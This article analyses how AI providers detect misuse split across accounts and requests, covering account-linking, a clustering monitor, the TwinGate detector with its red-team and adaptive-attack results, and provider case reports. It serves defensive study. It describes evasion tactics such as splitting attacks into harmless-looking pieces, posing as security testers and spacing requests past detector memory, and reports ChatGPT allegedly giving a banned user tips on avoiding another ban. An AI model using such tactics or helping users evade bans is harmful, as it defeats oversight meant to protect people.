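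Even so, few reports seem to lead to further inquiry. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, surveyed 19 American banks for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity of all kinds. At the banks that kept count, a median of 4% of the reports led to an inquiry from law enforcement. If that rate applied to every report, about one alert in 600 would have led to an inquiry. In Europe, Europol's *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) found that the authorities investigated about 10% of such reports further.

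These figures somewhat understate how useful the reports are, because police can search a database of them without contacting the bank. The trade group also represents companies that would like lighter duties. But the banks knew their customers' names, and still nobody pursued most of their alerts. Even an AI provider that could reliably link accounts should therefore not expect most of its flags to be correct.

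### One account, many people

Linking keys fail differently when many people use the model through one business. A reseller may pay for all its customers with one card and send their requests from one server. Every pair of customer accounts then shares both keys, whether or not the same person runs them. Within the reseller's traffic, *m* and *u* are therefore both 1, and a match adds log₂(1), or zero bits.

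The identifiers that OpenAI and Vercel recommend for end users can restore some of the lost information. But an identifier made from a username links only the requests from that username, so an operator with three usernames at one reseller has three identifiers. Only the reseller has the card and device records that might connect them. If the same person also has an account with a second reseller, neither reseller can see all of that person's activity. The provider could require resellers to link accounts themselves, but it would then depend on their skill and honesty.

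Proxies cause a similar problem with network addresses. Some of the addresses in Cao and colleagues' 2014 study belonged to proxies, public access points and cloud computing companies. A provider can give such addresses little weight, but then it has less evidence about an operator who uses them. Offices cause the same problem on a smaller scale, because colleagues often share a network and a company card.

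### Making accounts more expensive

A provider can also try to make extra accounts harder to get. CopyCatch relies on spammers reusing accounts because they are hard to replace. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring a government-issued identity document from organisations that wanted to use some of its more advanced models through their own software. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, so someone with a single document would need 180 days to verify three organisations, much longer than the six weeks of the fraud project.

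An identity check affects only the models that require it. An older or weaker model could write the page, the email text, the mailing code and the hosting instructions, since these are all ordinary requests. A provider could check every customer, but if ten in a million are misusers, it would ask 999,990 harmless people for identity documents. Some have no document that the provider accepts, and others, such as journalists with confidential sources, have good reasons not to hand one over.

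Requiring verification only for sensitive uses, as OpenAI's reviewed programme for cybersecurity work does, burdens fewer people. But it is less suitable for students and independent researchers, who may have no employer or client to vouch for them. It also does little against a campaign whose requests all look ordinary, because the operator never needs verified access.

Criminals may also use accounts that belong to somebody else. Facebook staff classified a sample of the malicious accounts that SynchroTrap had detected installing harmful apps. About 29% were fake, and attackers had taken over another 64% through malware or by tricking the owners. An identity check at sign-up would not have stopped those takeovers, because the owners were real. Later checks also had limited effect. Between 5% and 15% of the accounts detected in each part of the service were detected twice, some of them after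 passing a test sent to the account. In some cases the rightful owner may have passed the test.

Finally, a verified identity shows who holds an account but not whom they work with. Three members of a criminal group could each open an account with a genuine document, their own card and their own phone. Every linking key would correctly indicate three different people, but they could still combine the page, the email text and the mailing code.

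## Linking requests by their content when identities cannot be trusted

When several accounts share no payment card, device or address, a provider still has the text of their requests. Requests that serve the same project may have similar meanings, so the provider could search all its traffic by content to find requests that belong together.

### Near-copies

Researchers first used this idea to protect classifiers, such as programs that recognize images. An attacker who cannot see a classifier's inner workings may try to fool it by sending many slightly different versions of one input and studying the answers. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual defence. The classifier's owner stores past queries, compares each new query with them, and rejects the query or bans the account if its similarity to any stored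 query exceeds a threshold. Blacklight, a defence of this kind, reduced the success rate of some leading attacks to as low as zero.

Harmless queries can also be near-copies of each other, as with stills from a security camera (*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, 2026). The same paper notes that an attacker with several accounts can get past a defence that compares queries only within each account. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that comparing a query with earlier ones one at a time causes false positives, and that advanced attackers can adapt to it.

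Split projects are harder to detect this way. The attacks on classifiers depend on repeating almost the same query, but the fraud operator asks for each piece only once.

### Pieces about different subjects

The requests that make up a project may have little in common. Liao and colleagues give the example of someone who plans to sell fake concert tickets and asks about the security features of tickets, printing images at home, photographs for online listings, and resale sites. An ordinary embedding model would place each of these questions among harmless requests on the same topic, far from the other three.

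To measure how much this matters, the researchers took 334 projects, half of them harmful, which others had split into 2,005 requests. They hid these requests among 50,000 real queries from WildChat. For each request, an embedding model picked the most similar text from all the other requests and queries, and the pick counted as correct if it came from the same project. They tested the small general-purpose model MiniLM, both unmodified and after retraining it to place requests from the same project close together.

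| Material added to the 50,000 queries | MiniLM | Retrained MiniLM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 96% |
| 24 other complete projects | 85% | 91% |
| Five similar requests from other projects for each test request | 70% | 77% |

The ordinary model did better than the objection suggests. This may be partly because a program wrote all the pieces of each project from one description, so they may share more wording than a careful operator's requests would. Similar requests from other projects caused more difficulty than the amount of unrelated traffic. When the researchers added both, the five models they tested succeeded on only 51% to 62% of the harmful requests. A provider with millions of users would receive requests similar to almost anything an operator might ask.

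Even perfect linking would leave many errors in the judgement that follows. In another test, a judge model, Llama 3.1 8B, read each request together with the five that the retrained model considered most similar. It caught 76.5% of requests from harmful projects and flagged 9.0% of those from harmless ones. When given five requests that were actually from the same project, it caught 77.5% and flagged about 5%. A newer judge might do better.

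### Clustering requests as they arrive

The monitor in Brown and colleagues' 2026 study uses an ordinary embedding model but combines similarity with suspicion. It handles each request in six steps:

1. A standard monitor reads the request with the conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model produces an embedding of the same text, *e*.
3. A program compares *e* with the centre *c*ⱼ of each existing cluster and finds the cluster with the highest similarity, *e* · *c*ⱼ. If that similarity is above a threshold, the request joins the cluster and shifts its centre slightly. Otherwise it starts a new cluster.
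4. The cluster keeps a list of its most suspicious requests, without duplicates.
5. The program calls a judge if the new request has a high score, or if the cluster's *k* highest scores add up to more than a set total and at least *k* earlier requests are above a minimum score.
6. The judge, a language model, reads the new request alongside the most suspicious related ones, whichever accounts they came from, and allows or refuses it.

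Suppose *k* is 3, the required total is 1.2 and the minimum score is 0.3. Three accounts send related requests that score 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4. A stateless monitor that refuses only scores above 0.8 would allow all three. Their total is 1.35, so the next request to join the cluster goes to the judge.

The judge's instructions treat similar suspicious steps in different sessions as stronger evidence than repetition in one session. This makes sense for a distributed attack, but students working on the same security exercise would produce a similar pattern.

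The clusters make the search fast enough to run before the model answers. If the provider has 100,000 earlier conversations in 2,000 clusters, the program compares a new request with 2,000 clusters instead of 100,000 conversations. Regrouping all the conversations from scratch would take about five billion comparisons. Anthropic's Clio can regroup conversations periodically because it produces aggregate statistics, but a monitor that has to check each request doesn't have time to do so. Brown and colleagues therefore used stream clustering, a family of methods that database researchers developed in the 2000s for data that arrives continuously.

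### Results in simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on a mix of distributed hacking attacks and recorded harmless sessions, with the harmless sessions mostly from coding agents and programs that browse the web. They compared the monitor with a standard one that used the same model, gpt-4.1-mini, but read one context at a time.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
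|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Clustering helped moderately. It raised the detection rate by 11 percentage points, or five or six of the 50 attack tasks, in a test the researchers repeated five times with different harmless traffic. The standard monitor also did much better in this test than in the researchers' first demonstration of the attack, where it caught only 20%. That demonstration used different settings, so using its result as the baseline would overstate the benefit of clustering.

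The false alarms outnumbered the harmful conversations. At the higher ratio, a stream with 272 harmful conversations had 27,200 harmless ones, and refusing 1.47% of those produces about 400 false alarms. The test also provides little information about security professionals, because its policy prohibited the hacking exercises and most of the harmless sessions were ordinary programming or browsing.

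At 100 to 1, a more sensitive setting caught 85.0% of campaigns and refused 4.30% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor had to refuse 9.01% to catch as many. The sensitive setting also reduced the number of harmful steps before the first refusal in the slowest detections. It allowed 25.4, still enough for an operator to do considerable damage, compared with 37.2 for a version of the standard monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. Part of this improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns, because the researchers counted a missed campaign as detected at its end.

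About 99% of requests took little longer with the clustering monitor than with the standard monitor, because few requests needed the judge. Brown and colleagues report that the clustering monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large, but they did not test ratios of harmless to harmful traffic as high as a large provider would face.

### Two months of red-teaming

Six red-teamers tested the monitor for two months and could see its scores and clusters. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions, under 1,159 user IDs, and found two main weaknesses. The pieces of one attack were sometimes split across several neighbouring clusters, which delayed the judge's review. Ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues responded by searching a group of related clusters instead of one, removing duplicates, and showing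 the judge only the most suspicious requests.

The monitor caught 82% of the sessions in which someone tried to mislead the judge, and all 29 in which someone split a task within one conversation. The researchers report that when attacks were spread over several sessions and accounts, the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up elsewhere.

The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, which the researchers had not expected. People tried variants of the same attack from different accounts, and the variants fell into the same clusters. This suggests that the monitor works best against operators who repeat themselves. The fraud operator makes several different kinds of request. Those for the page, the email text, the mailing code and the hosting would probably join four different clusters, and none is suspicious enough to add much to a cluster's total.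 Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

### Training an encoder to recognize a shared aim

*TwinGate*, published in April 2026, describes a detector of the same name that tries to recognize pieces of one malicious project from text alone, even when their subjects differ. It uses an encoder, a model that produces embeddings, that was retrained to place the pieces of a project close together.

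*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) describes a detector that first retrains an encoder to group all harmful texts together and all harmless texts together. This could help identify a request that is harmful in itself, but it does not show which requests belong to the same project. TwinGate's training data instead gave each malicious project its own label.

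They used contrastive training, which adjusts an encoder so that texts with the same label become more similar and other texts less so. For a piece *i* of a malicious project, the loss, which training tries to reduce, is

*L*ᵢ = −(1/|*P*(*i*)|) Σₚ log [exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ₚ/*τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ⱼ/*τ*)]

where *z* is a text's embedding, *P*(*i*) is the set of other texts from the same project, and *p* runs over that set. The index *j* runs over every other text in the training batch, and the constant *τ* controls how strongly differences in similarity count.

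Suppose a batch contains the fraudulent page, the email text from the same project, and a harmless recipe, and *τ* is 0.2. If the page has a similarity of 0.2 to the email text and 0.6 to the recipe, the loss for the page is 2.13. If training raises the first similarity to 0.9 and lowers the second to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.02.

TwinGate's developers calculated the loss only for malicious pieces. The training pushes malicious requests away from harmless ones but does not pull harmless requests together. A version that also clustered harmless projects performed far worse. Liao and colleagues clustered harmless projects and still improved their results, probably because a match in their system only sends requests to a judge. In TwinGate a match leads directly to a refusal, so clustering the pieces of a harmless project would get them blocked.

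The developers also trained the detector on a sentence stating the overall aim of each malicious project. A request for a web page and a request for hosting may have little in common, but both relate to "set up a fake bank site". Training pulls both requests towards that sentence and therefore towards each other. Leaving these sentences out made the detector substantially worse.

The training and test data contained 8,681 malicious aims, about 250,000 harmless projects and about 600,000 unrelated harmless requests. The same three models split both the harmful and the harmless projects, so that the encoder could not distinguish them by writing style. None of the test projects appeared in training. TwinGate did nearly as well on attacks split by a model whose output was not in the training data. However, the test aims came from the same four collections as the training aims, so the result is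 weaker evidence of how TwinGate would perform on entirely new kinds of misuse.

### The second encoder

Some users ask almost the same harmless question, and the retrained encoder might mistake their requests for pieces of one project. TwinGate therefore has a second encoder, which the developers left unchanged, to measure ordinary similarity. Each new request goes through two checks:

- If the unchanged encoder finds that the request nearly repeats an earlier one, TwinGate gives it the same verdict as the earlier request.
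- Otherwise, the retrained encoder compares it with the stored requests, and TwinGate blocks it if it is similar enough to any one of them.

TwinGate caught about 77% of malicious projects while flagging fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A project counts as caught if any one piece is blocked, as in Brown and colleagues' study. On average, the first block came at position 2.65, after the attacker had already received between one and two answers.

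A sequential monitor that read a window of recent requests flagged more than 10% of harmless requests. Without user IDs, most requests in such a window would come from unrelated users, so this result does not show how well a window works when a provider can link requests to users.

TwinGate is also fast because its encoders are small and it does not use a language model as a judge. On four graphics processors, it handled more than 1,700 requests a second, compared with about 200 for monitors based on larger models.

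TwinGate's developers then tested it against an automated attacker, which succeeded in about 99% of cases without a defence and 9% with TwinGate. An attacker that had full knowledge of the system and adapted to it succeeded in at most 18% of cases. Attempts to fill the detector's memory with material meant to cause false alarms had no noticeable effect on harmless users.

### How much history it needs

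An operator who spreads requests over a long period might wait until the provider has discarded the earlier ones. *TwinGate* tested this tactic by spacing the pieces of each project as far apart as possible and limiting how many entries the detector could store. When the store was full, the detector merged similar old requests into one entry. It performed almost as well as with unlimited storage when the limit was a quarter of all requests, but noticeably worse at 15%.

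Even a quarter of the history is a lot of data for a large service. At 50 million requests a day, the six weeks of the fraud project would contain 2.1 billion requests, and a quarter of that is 525 million. Each of the two encoders has its own store, and one of the graphics processors in the test could hold about six million entries, so the provider would need about 175 processors. A large AI company could afford this, but the developers did not test how well merging works at that size.

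### Two strangers and one match

Because TwinGate treats one match as enough, it can link requests from unrelated people. In its data, a program split one malicious aim, burning down a house for the insurance money, into questions about overloaded circuits, old wiring and electrical cords. Suppose an apprentice electrician asks about overloaded circuits, and a week later a homeowner asks about old wiring. If the encoder has learned to place these questions close together, TwinGate will refuse the homeowner, even though neither request is suspicious and the detector allowed the first. It will then also refuse a third person who asks nearly the same question as the homeowner.

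The developers also tried requiring more matches, with thresholds that kept false positives below 0.2% of requests.

| Earlier matches required | Malicious projects caught | Average position of the first block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.40 |
| 3 | 51% | 4.11 |

The threshold is one match because that stops attacks earlier and is easier to compute. Requiring two would lower recall by only four percentage points, but strangers could still supply all the matches.

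Chance matches also become more common as the history grows. The accuracy tests used about 360,000 requests, roughly a tenth of the 3.62 million in the data. Suppose that a harmless request has a 0.2% chance of matching something in a history of that size, and that every stored request is equally likely to cause a match. With a history 100 times as long, a harmless request would have 0.2 matches on average, and TwinGate would block about 18% of harmless requests. The real increase could be smaller, because the first check handles repeated questions and chance matches may be concentrated in a few subjects. A stricter threshold would reduce chance matches, but it would also lower recall. The developers measured the detector's speed, but not its accuracy, with up to seven million stored requests.

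### The robustness bounds

*TwinGate* also gives two mathematical arguments that attackers cannot easily avoid detection. The first limits how many pieces of a project can be far enough apart to avoid matching:

*n* ≤ (2*R*/arccos *τ*ᵢ)^*d*

Here *τ*ᵢ is the similarity threshold, and arccos *τ*ᵢ is the smallest angle between two embeddings that do not match. *R* is the largest angle between the project's aim and any useful piece, and *d* is the number of dimensions in which the pieces vary.

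This limit can be far too high to matter. If *R* is 0.5 radians, the smallest angle is 0.25 and *d* is 10, the formula allows about a million pieces, while the fraud project needs four. To keep the limit below four, *R* could be only slightly more than half the smallest angle. The developers do not report measured values of *R* or *d*. They also assume that the training succeeded in placing every useful piece near the project's aim, but TwinGate missed 23% of projects, which suggests that the training does not always do this.

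The second argument is that wording that avoids a match gets harder to find with each piece. If each earlier piece rules out a share *γ* of the possible wordings, a random search for piece *i* needs about 1/(1 − *γ*)^(*i* − 1) attempts. This number grows exponentially, but a short project may end before it becomes large. If *γ* is 0.5, the fourth piece takes only eight attempts. It would take a million if each earlier piece ruled out 99% of the wordings.

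The formula also assumes that the exclusions are nearly independent and that the attacker guesses at random. The experiments with adaptive attackers are therefore better evidence than the bounds, though they cover only the methods the developers tried.

### Harmless requests for the same pieces

Neither study matched each attack request with harmless requests for the same thing. Sun, who also led the work on TwinGate, and colleagues did this in August 2026 with 91 programming tasks. They tested adapted versions of both detectors, with thresholds chosen to meet their strict limits on blocking harmless requests. Neither detector blocked anything.

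This is only weak evidence against the original systems. The adapted TwinGate at first read only 64 tokens of each request, although requests were typically more than 1,300 tokens long. After the researchers corrected this, almost all its similarity scores were so close to 1 that no threshold could usefully separate the requests. The adapted clustering monitor used a judge with only 2 billion parameters, which read at most 400 characters of each request.

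Their mathematical result applies more widely. Suppose an attacker gets one attempt at each piece, and nothing the provider can see distinguishes the attacker's requests from harmless ones for the same pieces. The lowest achievable attack success rate is then

max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*)

where *B* is the average number of harmless requests that the provider blocks. For a single project, *D* is the number of harmless requests for its least requested piece.

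Suppose that during the fraud project, 50 harmless people ask for a similar page, 40 for similar email text, 20 for mailing code and 60 for hosting. The provider can be certain of stopping the fraud, while turning away the fewest harmless people, by blocking every request for mailing code. If it tosses a coin to decide whether to block them all, it turns away ten harmless people on average and stops the fraud half the time. A better encoder could recognize mailing code more reliably, but it would not show which of the 21 people asking for the code intends to combine it with the other pieces. If the attacker can try again after a refusal, the same rate of blocking gives less protection.

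### Both detectors at the scale of a real service

Several differences make it hard to compare the two detectors' published results.

| | Clustering monitor | TwinGate |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of error | A harmless conversation with a refusal | A harmless request that the detector flags |
| Harmless traffic in the test | Recorded agent and web sessions, at 10 or 100 conversations per harmful one | Public collections of requests, with duplicates removed |
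| Use of labelled attacks | Setting thresholds | Training the encoder and setting thresholds |
| Final decision | A language model reads the related requests | A similarity threshold |

The clustering monitor's test is more realistic in that it used whole sessions in which agents carried out tasks. TwinGate's test covers far more requests and projects, but its data leaves out repeated questions, although real users constantly ask the same questions as each other. TwinGate also needs thousands of examples of split attacks. A provider has few confirmed examples from its own traffic, so it would depend on artificial ones, as the developers did.

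TwinGate's 0.2% false-positive rate is per request, so it can't be compared directly with the clustering monitor's 1.47%, which is per conversation. Suppose a service handles ten million harmless conversations a day, with five requests in each. At its published rate, the clustering monitor would refuse something in 147,000 conversations. TwinGate would flag about 100,000 of the 50 million requests, affecting nearly 1% of conversations if its errors were independent. On the same assumption, it would flag something in 9.5% of sessions where an agent makes 50 requests, well above the clustering monitor's rate.

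Even if either detector kept its accuracy at that scale, it would make too many mistakes for a provider to refuse requests or suspend accounts based on its matches alone. A provider could instead use the matches to decide which accounts to compare more closely. If a cluster contains requests from 50 accounts, the provider has to compare payment cards, devices and addresses for only 1,225 pairs of accounts, rather than the about 500 billion pairs among a million accounts. This would help only against an operator who had reused one of those details across accounts.

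## What AI providers have detected and how they respond

Researchers have tested most of these detectors only on simulated or staged misuse. Evidence from real AI services comes mainly from the providers, which publish reports about some of the operators they have caught.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a series of computer break-ins that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a program that split attacks on about 30 organisations into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate by itself, and gave them to separate Claude agents. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. A handful of the break-ins succeeded.

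Anthropic writes that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. It does not say how long the campaign had been running by then, or what connected the accounts. During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

The operators had split up the work, but at the busiest times their agents carried out several operations per second, which no person could do. Investigators would not have this clue in a low-and-slow campaign. Anthropic has since begun developing new techniques for investigating large distributed operations, which suggests that it found its existing ones inadequate.

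### Campaigns caught in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In the five cases below, the operators spread their work over sessions or accounts.

| Campaign | How the work was spread | What joined it | Response besides bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spying tools aimed at Iranians | Free accounts in 16 one-person organisations, with small sessions | Not stated | Shared findings with public and private partners |
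| Fake news in Bangladesh | 29 accounts that one person used in turn | Not stated | Built detectors for the operator's working pattern and told the platforms that carried the videos |
| Guidance software for rockets in Yemen | Many sessions | Not stated | Shared findings with public and private partners |
| Propaganda for an Iranian opposition group | Accounts with no shared infrastructure | Apparently a common AI agent platform and common instructions | Published the network's social media accounts and websites |
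| Dating apps with undisclosed AI personas | Many throwaway accounts, mostly from resellers | Mostly links to known reseller networks | Told other AI companies, Apple and Google |

Anthropic says at most that it found these campaigns through internal investigations. It does not say what prompted the investigations or how long any of the five campaigns had been running when it noticed them.

The phishing case is the most similar to the fraud project. Claude refused nine out of ten of the operator's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the operator split the projects into ordinary web-development tasks and spread them over smaller sessions. Even a stateless monitor could have flagged the refused requests, but a more careful operator would not have sent them. Anthropic does not say that these requests led to the discovery.

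The Yemeni case shows how much an operator can get before a provider bans its accounts. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group still used Claude to write flight-control software. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had also built simulation tools that work without Claude.

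In the dating-app case, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The instructions to the model read like those for an ordinary role-playing app, so a monitor could not have seen the deception in any single exchange. Linking the exchanges would have shown the scale of the operation, but to recognize the deception, a monitor would still have needed to know that the apps advertised their users as real people.

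When Anthropic does say what linked accounts, the link is usually technical. For example, a customer used one reseller's account for virus research, and Anthropic traced the account's logins to proxies also used by a group of accounts it had already banned. The Iranian opposition network is an exception. At least four of the people involved worked for the group's official media outlets, and the same written playbook appeared in all their workspaces. This suggests that content can link accounts in practice, although the fraud operator has no colleagues who need a shared playbook and so may not leave this kind of evidence.

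Linking accounts can also lead a provider to accounts used only for harmless work. Anthropic found nine accounts belonging to a Russian group that was developing software for a drone swarm, and eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work. Anthropic says it banned every account it could link to the people responsible in its weapons-development cases, which presumably included those eight. If one of the links had been wrong, a freelancer with no connection to weapons would have lost an account.

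### Distillation through false accounts

Distillation networks are much larger. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In its September report, it attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) says Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

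Dividing Anthropic's totals by the number of accounts and days gives a rough idea of how busy each account was.

| Company | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, over ten days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, over ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

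An account that sends six or 13 requests a day looks like an ordinary customer's. The volume becomes suspicious only after the provider has linked the accounts. Anthropic says it links accounts by looking for irregular activity and for metadata typical of proxy services, which resell access under false identities. It has also trained classifiers to recognise attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Alibaba's software made detection easier by adding the same prompt to every request, since a search for near-copies should find that repetition.

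These cases show that a provider can connect thousands of accounts that each look fairly normal. However, obtaining accounts in bulk leaves a pattern that one person with three accounts may not leave.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators found the accounts, but the researchers do not say how many each found, or how quickly.

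The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

The sample probably includes few operators who carefully split their work across accounts. The researchers chose accounts whose activity they could describe in detail, and the median account had used Claude for 16 different attack techniques. An operator who made two harmless-looking requests from each of five accounts would be unlikely to be included. The study also treats each account as a separate actor, so it does not show how many operators used several accounts.

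Detectors that count capabilities, such as Magnet, may rank a dangerous account too low. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, but it had used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. It stood out because its software chained the techniques together with little human help.

Neither this study nor the published cases can be used to calculate recall. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. If a provider describes 20 campaigns it caught, the total may have been 25 or 2,000, so its recall could be 80% or 1%.

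Campaigns that outsiders discover could provide a rough estimate of a provider's recall, the share of campaigns it catches. If journalists, police and other companies found ten campaigns on a provider's service, and the provider had already caught four of them, its recall would be about 40%. This assumes that outsiders and the provider do not tend to find the same conspicuous cases. Anthropic does not publish such a count, but outside tips revealed two of the nine influence operations in its September report. One tip came from investigators who study the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, and the other from OpenAI.

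### Tumbler Ridge

A ban does not help much if the same person can open another account. OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account eight months before she killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. OpenAI says she evaded the ban with a second account (paNOW, *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*, 2026).

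O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the company's decisions about the account in a letter to a Canadian minister. An automated system flagged the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered banning it and telling the police. They banned it but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a police referral. In this case, detection worked without linking requests that looked harmless.

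OpenAI also had a system for finding banned users who open new accounts. It missed the attacker's second account, which OpenAI discovered only after police had published the attacker's name. O'Leary does not say when the attacker opened the account, what details the system compares, or why it failed. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026), which summarises a magazine investigation, says ChatGPT reportedly gave the attacker tips on avoiding another ban. If so, OpenAI had a record of a conversation that referred to an earlier ban, a much more direct clue than a shared device or network address.

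The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reports the RCMP's confirmation that OpenAI contacted police after the shooting. According to Seek Your Sounds, the provincial government says OpenAI met with provincial officials the day after the attack, as previously arranged, but did not mention the shooter's ChatGPT account. The company asked the officials for a police contact the following day.

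In the letter, O'Leary promised that OpenAI would improve how it detects repeat offenders, prioritizing the most dangerous, and would periodically review the thresholds its automated systems use. OpenAI would also set up a direct contact with Canadian police. It had already relaxed its rules for referring cases to police, because someone planning violence may not mention a target, a method and a time to ChatGPT. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025.

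It is hard to tell how much has changed since. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) adds that there is no earlier figure to compare this with. OpenAI plans to start publishing reports in early 2027. They would be more informative if they showed how many referrals led the police to a real threat and how many banned users the company had caught returning.

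British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 for failing to warn the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The suit also alleges that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it had promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Victims and their families have filed dozens of other suits. In the column *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, the Korean lawyer Jeong (정, 2026) notes that nobody has yet proved that a report would have prevented the attack. Jeong also says that companies have an incentive not to search for dangerous conversations, because a company that does may take on more legal responsibility. It risks a negligence claim if it stays silent and a privacy claim if it reports.

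### Choosing a response

A provider that suspects an account can do many things short of calling the police. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* lists measures such as preventing a user from sharing content, and says that the company considers the severity of a violation and any earlier ones. Users can appeal. Some possible responses, roughly from mildest to most severe, are:

- **More cautious answers.** OpenAI says that ChatGPT will be more careful with information that someone could misuse when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence. This is a use of a stateful monitor that does not require the provider to accuse anyone.
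- **An identity check.** Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of access from a country it does not serve. It bans accounts that fail.
- **A temporary suspension.** ChatGPT now shows a warning to users who seek sexualised material about children and suspends them for 24 hours. Repeat offenders risk permanent removal, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026).
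- **A ban.** The provider can close one account or every account it links to an operator, and try to prevent new ones. OpenAI did both to a Cambodian scam operation that used ChatGPT for romance fraud and fake investments, as TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports.
- **A report to victims or the authorities.** This can stop harm that continues without the model, but it can also send the police to an innocent person's home.

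The right choice depends on how likely the suspicion is to be correct. Let *p* be the probability that an account belongs to a misuser, *H* the harm that a response would then prevent, and *C* the harm it would do to an innocent user. The response does more good than harm if *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*)

Suppose an identity check does one unit of harm to an innocent user and prevents 19 units if the user is a misuser. The check is worthwhile when *p*, the probability that the user is a misuser, is above 1/20, or 5%. If a ban does 30 units of harm to an innocent user and prevents 30 if the user is a misuser, *p* must be above 50%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a weak match between accounts may justify a check but not a ban.

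For a report about planned violence, *C* and *H* are both large, and *H* also depends on whether the police can act on the information. According to Seek Your Sounds, OpenAI has said it avoids reporting too readily because an unexpected police visit can be distressing.

Reports are much more common when a single item is enough to establish the offence. An image of child abuse is illegal whoever holds it, so a reviewer does not have to infer its purpose. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such material.

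### Acting early or learning more

A provider that bans an account as soon as it finds it may lose the chance to find the operator's other accounts. Suppose it discovers the fraud operator's third account in week four, just after the request for mailing code. If it bans that account immediately, the operator can still use the first account to ask about hosting two weeks later. If it waits, it may find a detail that connects the two accounts, but the operator may finish the project first.

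Anthropic's response has varied by case. It banned GTG-1002's accounts as it found them, when each further day could have meant another break-in. With distillation networks, it first tries to attribute the activity to an organisation instead of banning accounts one at a time. Delay is easier to justify there because the operators are copying the model, not attacking anyone.

Even large bans may have only a brief effect. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some accounts in the second pool had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which showed that the companies were using the same proxy services. Such a ban can produce evidence, because a provider can look for accounts that become busy just after others close.

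In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more transmissible. The classifier also blocked all the related exchanges, but Anthropic investigated further because the application named a military research institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic.

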